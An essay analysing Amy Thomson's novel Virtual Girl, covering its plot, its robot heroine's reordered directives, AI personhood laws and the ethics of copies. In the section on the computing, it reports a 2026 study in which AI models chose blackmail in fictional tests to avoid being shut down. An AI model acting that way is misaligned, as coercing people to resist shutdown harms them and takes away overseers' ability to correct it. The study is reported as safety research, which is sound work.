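# Amy Thomson's novel Virtual Girl (1993)

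## The book, its author and its story

*Virtual Girl* is American writer Amy Thomson's first novel, a science fiction story about Maggie, an artificial intelligence in a humanlike robot body. Arnold, a lonely programmer, builds her to be his perfect companion in a near-future United States where such machines are illegal. After an attack separates them, Maggie has to learn to live on her own.

Ace Books published the novel as a paperback original in August 1993. Author Wars' catalogue page for *Virtual Girl* lists a first printing of 248 pages at $4.99 and credits three people for the cover, one each for the background illustration, a photograph and a computer illustration.

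Thomson (born Miami, Florida, 28 October 1958) studied at the University of Idaho and began writing short stories after moving to Seattle, where *Virtual Girl* also begins. The book earned her the 1994 Campbell Award, science fiction's prize for the best new writer. *Thomson, Amy*, her entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, lists three later novels. In *The Color of Distance* (1995), a woman is stranded on a hostile planet, where the natives rescue her and alter her body so that she can survive. *Through Alien Eyes* (1999) brings her back to Earth with two of them. *Storyteller* (2003) takes place on a planet of islands that human colonists share with a native species. Jo Walton's appreciation of *Virtual Girl* wrongly dates the first two of these to 1999 and 2000. Thomson also published a story, "Buddha Nature", in *Analog* in 2013.

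Thomson is known mostly for her aliens. In Gizmodo's *Amy Thomson Gives Good Alien*, an interview about her later work, she explained that she starts each alien culture from an animal and its habitat: tree frogs for the natives of *The Color of Distance* and whale sharks for those of *Storyteller*. She also gives her aliens a very different way of reproducing, because she finds this gives them different drives and motives. Maggie has a woman's shape rather than one based on an animal, and her initial motives are the ones Arnold wrote.

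### A late and gentle kind of cyberpunk

The genre fiction database Worlds Without End lists *Virtual Girl* as cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction, prominent from the 1980s, about computer networks, corporate power and people on the margins of a near future. According to the *Cyberpunk* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the writer Bruce Bethke almost certainly coined the word for the title of a story published in 1983. The editor Gardner Dozois adopted it for a group of new writers led by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, and Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) settled what most people meant by it. "Cyber" comes from cybernetics and refers to a world in which global powers rule through information networks and people rebuild their bodies with machines and drugs. "Punk" comes from 1970s rock music and means young, streetwise, alienated and rude to authority.

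The critic Frances Bonner gave a more compact definition in 1992, naming four ingredients: computers, corporations, crime and corporeality, meaning everything to do with having a body. Lavigne (2008) uses Bonner's list to describe the standard plot in *Mirrorshade Women*, a McGill University doctoral thesis on cyberpunk by women. Corporations have become the only law, so the hero is a criminal, usually a hacker who works alone and breaks into their systems. He is happiest inside the network. Case, the hacker in *Neuromancer*, loses his access to it at the start of the book and feels imprisoned in his own flesh.

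By 1993 cyberpunk was familiar, and several of its original writers had tired of the name. Lavigne places *Virtual Girl* in a second wave, written mostly by women in the 1990s, which kept the settings but changed what the stories were about. She is not much concerned with where cyberpunk ends and looser "cyberfiction" begins, which seems right for Thomson's novel. The book has outlaw programs, networks and people with no money, but no lone hacker robbing a corporation.

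The novel also reverses the usual journey. Case wants to escape from his body into the machine, while Maggie starts as a program, acquires a body and is delighted with it. The line that stuck with the reviewer Paula Johanson was "A Body was a wonderful peripheral!" (a peripheral is a device that plugs into a computer, such as a printer). Johanson (1994), in a review also titled *Virtual Girl*, called the novel much more "user-friendly" than was then fashionable for cyberpunk.

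The genre already had artificial minds, such as those that hold citizenship in *Neuromancer* and those that stage a revolution in Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982). Thomson differs in making one machine's growing up the subject of the whole book. The Encyclopedia's entry on her compares it with John Sladek's robot novels, which follow a robot from innocence to experience as other novels follow a child, and describes Thomson as kinder, less sharp and more willing to let things turn out well. Walton (2008), in *At the edge of humanity*, cares most about how Maggie makes friends, learns compassion and becomes a person, and says that *Virtual Girl* is not an adventure story, despite its exciting moments.

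Most of the story takes place among the poor. Walton praises the solidity of the places, especially the shelters and laundromats, and describes a future that has grown out of the past and present without becoming shiny. That future has dated. One Goodreads reviewer reports that the story is set in 2018, in an America with public phone booths and no mobile phones or wifi. Another, who disliked the book, notes that the hoboes now ride hover trains and that Maggie's entire program fits on a few CD-ROMs. These details come from the reviewers, but they fit Walton's picture of a world in which someone steals the codes to a computerised railway to hitch a ride like a tramp in the 1930s.

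### What happens

Arnold Dexter is the son of a rich New York executive, and according to a Goodreads reviewer, the family company makes artificial intelligence. He has run away to Seattle to build Maggie where neither his father nor the law will interfere. Lavigne quotes page 5, where Arnold thinks that "his Maggie would live, and that would cure his isolation". She could never reject him, because he has not designed her with the ability to do so.

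Arnold has given Maggie a complete female body because he is a perfectionist, and according to page 6 "he wouldn't sully his Maggie by having sex with her". Some accounts of the book suggest otherwise. One Goodreads reviewer, who read it at thirteen, remembered Maggie as a companion and lover, and in the introduction to the Gizmodo interview her creator molests her before she is a year old. The second description is hard to reconcile with page 6. But page 6 gives only Arnold's intentions at the start, and a man who thinks of a woman as something he might sully is not harmless. Walton calls him "a little loopy and a little sinister".

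Arnold teaches Maggie how to move and speak, partly from films and television, and then takes her out to live on the street. Accounts differ on why a rich man's son would live there. Johanson says that he can get at very little of his trust fund and that the two of them are short of money. Walton writes that he spends the fund on illegal electronics and wants to be homeless, and Lavigne also writes that he prefers that life. Both explanations may be true. Maggie, whom he built to look after him, now has to do so among desperate people, and she gets him to spend time on those worse off than himself. During these first months she also misunderstands something he says, and as a result her own survival becomes her top priority.

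The turning point comes on page 103, about two-fifths of the way through the book, when a man with a knife attacks. Maggie's security program takes over her body and kills him while she watches in horror. In the aftermath she loses Arnold, who until now has been the only person she had to please and the only one who explained the world to her.

The next part of the story is known mostly from readers' memories, and the outline is more certain than the details. One Goodreads reviewer traces Maggie's route from the desert Southwest to New Orleans and finally to New York. The reviewer who read the book at thirteen recalls that her batteries give out in the desert, and that she lies for some time as if asleep inside her own body until somebody finds her. A road trip then takes her to New Orleans. Johanson, who reviewed the book within a year of publication, confirms the setting, a drowned city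 run by the krewes, the clubs that put on the Mardi Gras parades. On her travels Maggie befriends prostitutes, who in this future need a licence and still barely earn a living.

Lavigne's thesis mentions two events from this middle stretch. On page 154 Maggie confronts the security program and merges with it, so that it no longer acts against her will. Later she sleeps with Marie, also known as Murray, whom Lavigne describes as a bisexual transvestite and a Goodreads reviewer describes as a trans woman. The reviewer says Marie is the first person Maggie tells that she is a robot. Maggie gets no physical pleasure from sex but is glad of what it teaches her about people. It also leaves her lonely, and on page 172 she reflects on how different she is from humans, which she does not like to think about.

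Some of that loneliness ends when she meets Turing, a self-aware program. In the novel, such programs can exist with or without a body. His name recalls the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing a machine's intelligence through conversation. Two Goodreads reviewers place him in a library's computer, though one is not quite sure. Walton mentions that such programs are hiding in the cracks of the system. Maggie is therefore not the only one of her kind, but she is unusual in being able to walk about, and she helps Turing get a body too.

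Maggie then finds Arnold again. Lavigne passes over the reunion, but two reviewers give consistent accounts of it. The Goodreads reviewer says that Arnold still thinks of Maggie as his creation, and that she has to defend herself against the consequences. Utopia State of Mind's *Virtual Girl by Amy Thomson*, a book blogger's review, connects the quarrel to the laws on artificial intelligence and to Arnold's failure to see that Maggie is now different from any other robot he might build and from any other copy of herself. (By this time, copies are a real issue for her.) Their first parting was an accident, but this time she chooses to leave him.

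Thomson confirms this in Maggie's letter to Arnold on page 247, one page before the end. Maggie writes, "I am sorry that I left you the way that I did," and explains that she needed her freedom. She is happy and hopes that he, Sue and the children are too, so Arnold has evidently found human company. She asks him not to look for her. By then she is building bodies for other self-aware programs, the same illegal work Arnold was doing at the beginning, except that her bodies are for minds that already exist. Two Goodreads reviewers, one who recommends the book and one who would throw it away, complain that the last chapters are rushed. The complaint is plausible, since those chapters cover a reunion, a quarrel, an escape and a new career.

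### Two points of view

Thomson tells the story from the points of view of Arnold, an inventor, and Maggie, the machine he creates. Walton singles out the passages in which Maggie becomes conscious, which are told from her point of view. A simpler book would have kept to Arnold's perspective, as stories about inventors and their creations often do, and shown Maggie only as something he watches and worries about.

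The gain is clearest in the early chapters, when Arnold and Maggie live at close quarters and understand very little of each other. The reader has already learned about Arnold's fears and his ideas about purity on pages 5 and 6. By page 19 the story is following Maggie, who has been watching films and wants to know why people press their mouths together and sometimes end up in bed. Her programming doesn't explain it, so she asks Arnold, who becomes awkward and inarticulate. On page 20 she practises walking like film stars. She enjoys Gene Kelly and John Wayne, but her Marilyn Monroe makes Arnold very uncomfortable "for some reason", so she drops it. The reader knows why it bothers him, but Maggie has noted only that it does, and treats it as a fault to correct.

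The same page shows that Maggie has preferences Arnold never asks about. He likes her Humphrey Bogart voice best, because it is funny, but the permanent voice he gives her is that of Annette Funicello, the wholesome star of 1960s beach films. Maggie thinks it pleasant enough, but she would rather have had Bogart's because it made him laugh. Arnold would see this as adjusting a setting on a machine, while for Maggie it is a small disappointment, and an odd one, because even her objection to his choice is a wish to please him.

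The reviewer at Utopia State of Mind writes that Arnold is used to being the subject who looks, but here the reader watches the object look back at him. On that reading, he starts to lose his hold over the story when Maggie wakes up, long before she defies him. This approach works less well for Arnold as a character. Walton had no doubts about Maggie but hesitated over whether Arnold was plausible before deciding that such people probably exist. One Goodreads reviewer found him a stock figure, the unkempt white geek, though another thought Thomson got his assumptions about women exactly right.

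Showing both Arnold's and Maggie's thoughts also lets Thomson set up the accident that the plot depends on. Page 27 gives the sentence Arnold says to Maggie, and page 29 gives the shorter one she hears.

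## How Maggie's mind is built and how it changes

Losing half a sentence can change Maggie's life because of how Arnold designed her. Her mind runs on directives, programmed instructions that rank what she must do or protect. At first Arnold ranks highest, and her task is to keep him happy and comfortable. By the time he speaks to her on page 27, she has also learned to interpret what she senses and to copy people, and both affect how she understands his words.

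### What Arnold builds and what he teaches

In the novel's first line, as quoted on LibraryThing, Arnold smooths a pair of "battered data gloves" over his hands. Data gloves turn the wearer's hand movements into computer commands, so he is apparently shaping Maggie's program by hand, and he works alone. He is confident that she can never reject him only because he left that ability out of her "design specs". That might be enough if her program never changed, but Arnold also wants a companion who learns, and a program that learns can pick up things its author never put in.

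Maggie's learning starts badly. The details of this stage come from readers, several of whom remember it better than anything else in the book. A commenter on Walton's essay says a favourite part was Maggie growing into a person from a heap of code that could not process the data streaming into it. A Czech reviewer on Goodreads also picks out her first steps and how she learns to handle information, and sees parallels with the human mind. According to Walton, Maggie has to learn to prioritise. This is a sensible problem to give her, because a microphone picks up both a voice and the hum of a refrigerator without marking which one to listen to. To follow the voice, Maggie has to treat the hum as less important. She therefore needs some idea of importance before she can perceive much at all, well before Arnold uses the word about her.

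Maggie next learns by imitation. On page 20 she finds the actors' walks hard at first but easier with practice, and their voices easy because she already has samples on file. She sees nothing significant in the difference between John Wayne's walk and Marilyn Monroe's, and learns which to keep from Arnold's laughter and discomfort, not from the films. He is in effect programming her a second time, perhaps without knowing it. Utopia State of Mind sees many parallels in the novel between programming and socialisation, and this is a good example. A human girl could learn the same lesson in the same way, though she would probably have other people around to contradict Arnold.

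### The misheard sentence

On page 27 Arnold says, "Maggie, you are the most important thing I've ever done. I need you." Maggie is overloaded with input and loses the end, so on page 29 she hears only "Maggie, you are the most important thing."

The words Maggie didn't hear would have limited what Arnold said about her importance. "I've ever done" makes her more important than anything else he has made, but leaves open whether she is more important than he is. "I need you" gives her a reason to keep herself in working order, which is that Arnold needs her. If she had heard all of it and filed it as an instruction, she might have moved her own survival up a little, as a means of looking after him, and still ranked him first. Without those words, the fragment she heard puts her above everything, including him.

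| | First priority | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Before page 27 | Arnold's happiness and comfort | Maggie's own survival |
| After page 29 | Maggie's own survival | Arnold's happiness and comfort |

A person who heard only those words would guess at the rest or take them as a compliment. Maggie exists to serve Arnold's wishes, so she treats the words as an instruction and demotes him out of obedience. The mistake would also be hard to reverse, since a later order to put him first would come from someone who now ranks second.

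Jeanne Gomoll summarises the scene a little differently in the 1993 *Long List* of books that the jury of the Otherwise Award, a prize for fiction about gender, thought worth mentioning. In her version Arnold says "You are the most important thing to me", and Maggie "entirely re-programs herself". Her wording makes Arnold's line a declaration of love. On page 27 it is closer to a maker's pride in his best work, which suits Arnold better. "Entirely" is also too strong, because although the order of Maggie's directives changes, she still cares for Arnold, hates violence, and stays with him until the attack separates them.

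The only direct evidence of why Arnold doesn't notice the change comes from the Goodreads reviewer who read the book at thirteen. This reader remembers a passage in which Maggie's command structure becomes more organic and more elegant than Arnold had planned, with self-preservation at its core, where he cannot see it. If that memory is right, he could inspect her program and still miss the change. Her behaviour would not reveal it either. She has always needed to stay in working order to look after him, so on most days she would act the same way whether she put him first or herself. Johanson describes her learning, during their time on the street, to find things in dumpsters and to stop people from stealing her shoes while Arnold sleeps. Either priority would explain these actions. Arnold could tell which one she was following only if he and Maggie needed different things.

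### The security program

Maggie's software includes a security program, which defends her, by force if necessary. After the reordering, part of her becomes self-assertive and aggressive, which frightens her. She believes this part belongs to the security program and looks for ways to override it. By page 103 she has put up blocks to hold it back, but they do not last. This may be because the program is now acting on her first directive, while her objections come from lower in the order.

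When the man with the knife attacks, the program breaks through the last of the blocks and Maggie emits a focused blast of sound. He staggers back, covers his ears and drops the knife. Although he is now unarmed, she lifts him over her head and drops him headfirst on the pavement, crushing his skull. The program can detect a threat, but it seems unable to detect when the threat is over. Maggie can, but she is too shocked to do so and regains control only when he is dead.

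Thomson is careful to use "she" for both the Maggie who watches and the Maggie who attacks: "She watched as she let out a piercing, focused blast of sound." A few lines later, Maggie is horrified at what *she* has done. If Thomson had written the scene as a possession, with a killer controlling an innocent girl, Maggie could have blamed the program. Arnold can't infer her new ranking from the attack, because the man threatened both of them.

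Maggie settles matters with the program on page 154, where it appears to her as her own reflection. It rudely tells her that she has lousy reflexes and is a coward. But it puts much of the blame on Arnold, who "spent too much time teaching you to be shy and retiring" and so left her too afraid to defend even him. Arnold wanted her to be gentle and also to look after him on the street, but the lessons on page 20 made her gentle in a way that left her less able to protect him. The reflection is not entirely fair to her, because some of what it calls cowardice was a justified reluctance to kill a man.

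Until now Maggie has tried to shut the program out. The reflection proposes that they merge, arguing that neither can survive without the other. It warns her, "When we merge, you'll change, and I'll change". She accepts, and the two become one mind, combining the timidity that the book treats as feminine with an aggression it treats as masculine. Afterwards Maggie can defend herself, and she decides for herself when to do so.

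Maggie agrees to become someone slightly different because the reflection appeals to her survival, which has been her first directive since page 29. If she still put Arnold first, she might have wanted to ask him before altering what he had made, or might have seen little reason to carry on without him. This is the first large change to her mind that she has accepted knowingly, but survival became her first directive by accident. I don't think Thomson means this to spoil the choice, and it need not, since people don't choose their wish to stay alive either.

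### A written mind and a grown one

Walton compares the passages in which Maggie becomes conscious to Greg Egan's *Orphanogenesis*, and points out that Thomson's came four years earlier. *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), an excerpt from the novel *Diaspora*, describes the birth of a mind in 2975 in Konishi polis, a community of software people whose hardware lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra.

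A program called the conceptory, which is not conscious, grows this mind from a "mind seed", a string of a billion short instruction codes. The founders of the polis translated the first seeds from human DNA nine centuries earlier. Each position in the string can hold any of 64 codes. At some positions, only one code is known to produce a working mind. At others, several codes are safe and produce different temperaments or tastes. At the rest, nobody has tried more than one code. The conceptory normally follows parents' wishes, but it occasionally creates an orphan, choosing at random among the safe codes and changing the code at a thousand of the untested positions to test the effects.

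The seed then copies itself many times. Each copy carries out different instructions depending on its surroundings, much as the cells of an embryo do, so the regions of the mind specialise. The orphan begins to resemble Maggie once it can take in data, because it too has far more available than it can use. It sends out random requests and gets thousands of error messages before one returns a picture of a lion from the library. It calls up the picture repeatedly until the novelty wears off. Its attention eventually settles into a balance between a drive for new things and a drive for recurring patterns.

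Later the orphan looks for company and imitates the citizens it meets, even copying the signals that identify them. When one of them snaps at it, the orphan is riveted, because nobody has ever paid it so much attention. Maggie similarly works to make Arnold laugh. But she has one particular person to please, and he can disappoint her, whereas the orphan at this stage finds an insult as rewarding as a welcome.

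Both minds also develop through a mistake. The orphan joins a crowd watching an asteroid, assumes they do not know where it is going, and flies ahead of it to show them. They are actually waiting for a laser to push the asteroid slightly off course. To make sense of its error, the orphan has to separate what it believed from what the others believed. Its model of itself then links up with the mind it represents, and the orphan, now named Yatima, says, "I know what I'm thinking." Yatima's mistake is corrected within minutes, while Maggie acts on hers and it becomes part of who she is.

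Egan's story also helps explain why Maggie needs the merger. Some communities in the story assemble their citizens from finished parts. Konishi grows its citizens instead, because parts that develop together adjust to one another, and nobody has to resolve conflicts between them afterwards. Maggie is much more like an assembled mind. Her gentle manners and her security program developed separately and conflict with each other, so on page 154 she has to make the adjustments that a grown mind would have made before it woke up.

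The two stories differ most over who controls the result. The conceptory checks the orphan after every round of growth and can end the process if something goes wrong. On the 5,023rd check, the orphan meets the polis's definition of self-awareness, and the conceptory gives up all power over it. From then on, only Yatima can reprogram Yatima. Egan's citizens have planned for the point when a maker must give up control, but Arnold hasn't. They are also more cautious about prediction than Arnold, who trusts his design specs. In Konishi, the only reliable way to learn what most untried changes will do is to grow the mind and see.

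### How good is the computing?

Thomson gives much less technical detail than Egan, and some readers have objected to the detail she does give. Reviewers on Goodreads complain of forced "technobabble", "poetic" descriptions of how programming works and "seriously large technological holes". Another noticed oddities in what a program is supposed to feel as it probes a network. A LibraryThing reviewer found the shelters and laundromats much more realistic than the technology. But Johanson, writing in 1994, was glad that nobody needs a doctorate in computer science to follow the book.

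Most of these flaws do little harm. The CD-ROMs that hold Maggie's mind are far too small, but the plot needs only that somebody can store and copy her, which matters later when a copy watches the original die. The poetic style is also defensible, since these passages describe how things seem to Maggie rather than how her code works.

The Goodreads reviewer who disliked the technobabble also makes a more serious complaint. He found Maggie unconvincing as an android, a robot built to look human, because she is far too childlike and human. If he is right, better computing detail would not fix the problem, because Maggie would never have been machine-like enough to develop from a machine. Walton disagrees and finds her plausible and "wonderfully alien". The quoted pages partly support both readers. Any affectionate child might want to make Arnold laugh, as Maggie does. But a child would be unlikely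 to miss the difference between Wayne's walk and Monroe's, and no child would rearrange her whole scheme of values because she missed the end of a sentence.

That rearrangement is the most important hole, because the rest of the plot depends on it. Engineers routinely guard against truncated messages, for instance by sending the length with the contents so that the receiver can reject a fragment. Arnold, a perfectionist about anatomy, lets a fragment of conversation rewrite Maggie's top priority without any check. This is bad engineering, but it is believable from him because he works in secret, with no colleague to review his design, and has built a companion for whom everything he says matters enormously.

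The directives have dated more than the accident. Developers still write instructions for language models, but much of a model's character comes from training on many examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why models made by their company, Anthropic, sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that where safety training had left gaps, a model fell back on expectations about AI that it had probably learned from science fiction. Training it on examples of resisting similar temptations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Maggie's film lessons resemble this training more than her directives do, since she too picks up a manner from stories and from someone's reactions. The comparison fails at the misheard sentence, because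 seven words permanently change Maggie's whole ranking. Something a user says can change how a model behaves for the rest of a conversation, but it does not by itself alter the trained model. The motives also differ. One model in the tests reasoned towards blackmail by citing its "primary directive" to serve American interests, which it could not do once decommissioned. Its reason for surviving was its task, as Maggie's might have been if she had heard Arnold out.

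## Law, identity and empathy: what makes Maggie a person

Maggie ranks her own survival first, but she can survive only if other people let her. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, her society has outlawed "independent artificial intelligences". The ban can't cover all artificial intelligence, because Arnold's family company makes it and is evidently still in business. "Independent" probably refers to programs that act outside an owner's control. That would include Maggie from the day her priorities changed, and perhaps from the day she woke up.

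Arnold breaks this law by building Maggie, whose very existence is illegal. One Goodreads reader half remembers that the authorities arrest Arnold for making an illegal AI, which he would have to expect. Maggie hides because she is afraid that people will destroy her. She can't stop breaking the law, and she would have little hope of surviving if she gave herself up. Her position gets worse on page 103, when she kills a man with a knife while defending Arnold. A human companion could have gone to the police afterward, but Maggie would have to explain how she lifted the man over her head.

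### Hiding, with and without a body

Other self-aware programs live under the same ban. Turing hides from it in his library computer, while Maggie passes as human. Walton says she has a human shape because Arnold is very peculiar and because she can help him get by on the street. The ban is a third reason, since nobody who takes her for a human has grounds to destroy her. Living among homeless people probably helps too, because a woman with no papers and no past is not unusual there.

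Turing depends on the library's computer, and he might have nowhere to go if the staff replaced it or noticed him using it. When Maggie helps him get a body, she gives him a means of escape but also exposes him to new ways to die. She should know this, since she has faced a knife and run out of power in the desert. A Goodreads reviewer who enjoyed the part with Turing wished that Maggie had told him more about human life. More of those conversations might also have shown how far Turing himself wants a body, and how far Maggie assumes he does because she loves having one.

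Whether she commits Arnold's crime in doing this depends on what the law bans. Arnold made a new mind, while Turing already existed, which might count in Maggie's favour if the ban is on making AIs. But if the ban is on independent AIs, what she did would count against her, because a program that can walk out of the building is more independent than one that can't.

### The quarrel over the bills

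The law becomes urgent late in the book, when Maggie and Arnold meet again and quarrel. In Utopia State of Mind's account, "the wording of the bills" and Arnold's attitude force Maggie to protect herself. No other account mentions bills. The same reviewer's shorter version on Goodreads omits them, and the other reviewer who describes the reunion doesn't connect it with the law.

Since these are bills, legislators in the novel are apparently about to change the law, though the reviewer doesn't say how. A harsher ban would threaten Maggie whatever Arnold thought of her. His failure to tell her from other robots would matter more if the bills legalized some AIs but treated them as interchangeable, for instance by letting a maker license a design and scrap the illegal prototype. Arnold might then support a bill in good faith, believing it would save Maggie because it preserved her design, while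 she saw that it would kill her. This is a guess, but it would explain why the reviewer blames both the wording and Arnold.

Such a bill would also show that banning the making of AIs is different from refusing them legal personhood, the standing to hold rights and duties. A ban applies to makers and doesn't settle what anyone owes to a mind that already exists. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, for example, but a cloned child would still have a child's rights. A government could also let companies build whatever minds they liked and give those minds no rights. Maggie suffers from the ban, but repealing it would not be enough to make her safe, because without legal personhood she would presumably belong to Arnold.

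Two American states have denied AI legal personhood without banning AI itself. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and legislators to grant or recognise it for a longer list that includes weather and astronomical objects. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the Idaho law's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. He objects that legal persons have never had to be human, since corporations and ships already qualify, and both states let corporations remain legal persons. On the dominant theory he describes, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so a legislature could admit or exclude Maggie without learning anything about her. In Utah today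 Arnold could build her openly, but she could not own her batteries or sue a man who took her apart. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a similar law proposed by a Kentucky legislator in September 2026 would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. Under that law, Arnold could not escape any blame he bore for the death on page 103 by blaming Maggie.

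The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer to the novel's ban, though it has not become law. Maggie is hardly a superintelligence in the ordinary sense, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a wide range of tasks, and she arguably matches them. In Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a system has to exceed human ability, which would probably exclude her. According to Reason's critical reading of the text, *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill would also ban possessing a system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. If Maggie had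 such a trait, Arnold would be breaking the law by keeping her as well as by building her. He could face up to twenty years in prison, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors have in mind machines that could overthrow a government, but if the law covered Maggie, she would face the destruction she fears in the novel.

### The copy who watches

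None of these laws could settle whether Maggie has moral personhood, that is, whether her interests count for their own sake whatever her legal standing. Nor would they help Arnold, whose mistake is about *which* Maggie he is dealing with. That question should be unavoidable when a copy of Maggie, who backs up her memories on CD-ROMs, watches the original die and carries on as Maggie. This account of the episode comes from a 2025 Goodreads review by Joel Miller, who found it horrific and fascinating and complained that the book then dismisses it.

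Arnold's failure to tell Maggie from another robot or another copy makes some sense from his point of view. He built her to cure his isolation, and a second Maggie might do that as well as the first. Even his great compliment on page 27, that she is the most important thing he has ever *done*, praises her as an achievement, which he could repeat. By page 247 he has Sue and the children for company, so he did not need Maggie herself to end his isolation.

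Utopia State of Mind says that experience has made Maggie unique, which clearly distinguishes her from a new robot. If Arnold loaded his original program into another body, that robot would know nothing about the killing, the merger with the security program or New Orleans. It might not even put its own survival first, because it would not have heard the broken sentence that led Maggie to do so. Her experience also distinguishes her from an old backup. Discs from the Seattle days would restore a Maggie who still wanted Humphrey Bogart's voice because it made Arnold laugh.

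This argument works much less well against a new copy. At the moment of copying, both Maggies remember the same journey and friends, and neither has had an experience the other lacks. They begin to differ only afterwards, when one is dying and the other is watching. If experience were all that made Maggie irreplaceable, almost nothing would be lost when the original died, perhaps a few minutes of memory. Miller's horror suggests that more is lost. The original was also someone to whom things were happening, and a healthy duplicate would not have kept that from ending when she died.

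The surviving Maggie is herself the copy, which makes her position awkward. To claim her friendships and her past, she has to believe that copying preserves most of what matters about a person, but to resist Arnold, she has to believe that another copy would not be good enough. She can believe both only if she distinguishes being replaceable to other people from being replaceable to herself. A later copy could build the same bodies, write the same letter to Arnold and remember Marie just as fondly, and her friends might never notice. But the Maggie it replaced would be dead, and she does not want to die. That wish seems a better reply to Arnold than her uniqueness, since it would protect her even if nothing interesting had ever happened to her.

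Thomson's premise already contains a harder version of the problem. Maggie's first directive comes from a sentence about "Maggie", and for a while two minds can answer to that name. The original could reasonably interpret the directive in two ways: she might regard the copy's survival as her own and accept death calmly, or she might fight to keep the body she is in. The backups raise a similar but smaller puzzle, because someone who keeps them might come to think of death as losing a week of memories. Miller's complaint is fair, because a novel so interested in what Maggie is could have included a chapter on this.

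Hoel and Aguirre (2026) would see the scene as a warning. In *The Rights Monster*, they argue that giving personhood to today's AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. In their view, humanlike rights must be grounded in the right kind of consciousness. Current systems probably have none, any they did have would be the wrong kind, and the swarm-like way the newest systems run makes this worse. Most of this argument does not apply to Maggie. Thomson narrates her thoughts, so the reader has evidence of consciousness that no judge in the story could obtain, and for nearly the whole book she is one mind in one body. While she is two, the natural conclusion is that there are two persons and one of them dies. That is manageable with two, but it would be much less so if Maggie could make a thousand copies of herself, each with the same claim to her name and her friends.

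### Learning to care about strangers

If Maggie's interests matter, they matter whether or not she cares about anyone else's. But much of the novel is about how she comes to care about others, and Walton treats that as the story of how she becomes a person.

Maggie learns empathy among people who have very little, in shelters and laundromats and on trains. Johanson points out that the people she notices are worse off than she and Arnold are, because they have neither her strength nor his knowledge and access to wealth. Arnold went to live on the street but apparently paid little attention to the other people there until Maggie taught him to make time for them. Maggie runs on batteries, so she presumably doesn't search dumpsters for her own food, and she has to learn that hunger matters without ever having been hungry.

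She also learns what it is like to need help. When her batteries fail in the desert, her strength is useless and she can only wait for somebody to find her. The people she later meets on the road help her cope with losing Arnold. Johanson ends her review by asking whether we can always depend on "the kindness of strangers", which is all Maggie has in the desert. The phrase comes from Tennessee Williams's play *A Streetcar Named Desire*, which is also set in New Orleans. Johanson adds that Maggie gains confidence from finding hope and caring in herself and in others. This is plausible, since Arnold had taught her that he was the only person who mattered.

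Jonathan Scotese, reviewing the book on Goodreads in 2015, thought its message was that privilege corrupts white people while minorities are virtuous victims, and that its characters were caricatures. He also worried that he had become defensive and misjudged it. Johanson, by contrast, admires how quickly Thomson can bring a character to life. If Scotese is right, the people Maggie meets barely test her compassion, because it is easy to be kind to good people. The man with the knife is a better test. He has threatened her and Arnold, who come first and second in her directives, and she is still horrified to have killed him.

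Scotese's description of Maggie also suggests a more basic objection. He writes that her maker, Arnold, intended her to be an innocent and caring companion. If so, her compassion may be just a working feature, like her voice, and would reflect Arnold's skill rather than anything about her.

But Arnold built Maggie to care for him. Strangers in a shelter were not part of that design, and spending time with them takes her away from looking after him. Her concern for him may simply have spread, as a program made to recognise one face might begin to recognise others. Children's sympathy may well spread from their parents to other people in the same way, and nobody thinks less of it for that. Having a maker doesn't settle much by itself either, since people don't choose the upbringing that made them kind.

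The objection still has some force in the early chapters. Maggie's horror on page 103 could come from the gentleness Arnold drilled into her, and on page 154 her own reflection accuses her of being "afraid for all the wrong reasons". The later evidence is stronger because it comes after the merger. Arnold never told her to help Turing, but she does, at some risk to her survival, which she now ranks above everything else. In her last letter to Arnold, whose happiness was once her task, she wishes him well and leaves his happiness to him, which a companion working to specification would not do.

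Self-interest does not seem to fully explain Maggie's kindness. Kindness is often useful on the street, where a person who shares what she finds will probably have friends when her shoes go missing, but Maggie gains no obvious protection from building bodies for outlawed programs. Miller, the reviewer who described the copying scene, thinks her search for a purpose has a tacked-on ending, and the hurried last chapters do little to weaken his criticism. Still, the work suits her, since a body was the first thing anyone gave her and it delighted her.

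Maggie's compassion is good evidence that she has become more than Arnold designed, but it is less clear that it makes her a person. Plenty of people have no compassion and are still persons. Her attacker is one of them, and his death would not be so terrible to her if he were not a person. Maggie also had interests before she had learned much about anyone else's. On page 20 she wanted one voice and received another, and if that small disappointment mattered at all, she already had some claim to moral personhood. Others may have owed her something from the start, and on the road she learns that she also owes things to them, which is closer to becoming an adult than to becoming a person.

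Another Goodreads reviewer noticed that Thomson alludes to *The Velveteen Rabbit*, Margery Williams's 1922 story in which a toy becomes real because a child loves it. Arnold's need for Maggie doesn't make her real. If anything, it keeps her a toy, and she grows mostly after losing him. According to the book's description on Goodreads, Maggie herself must decide whether she is "a collection of microchips" or a person. That makes some sense, since the law has already decided against her and Arnold hasn't thought to ask.

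Scotese also complains that Maggie is far too childlike and human to convince him as an android. That objection, if right, would weaken the case for her personhood more than any fault in the computing. If Thomson has just put a human child in a robot's body, Maggie's empathy is not evidence about machines, because Thomson supplied it at the start. Maggie worries about the hungry and makes friends much as a good-hearted girl might, and it is hard to find an act of compassion in the book that only a machine would have thought of. Scotese concedes that she works as a naive observer, which is a large part of her role in the scenes among the homeless.

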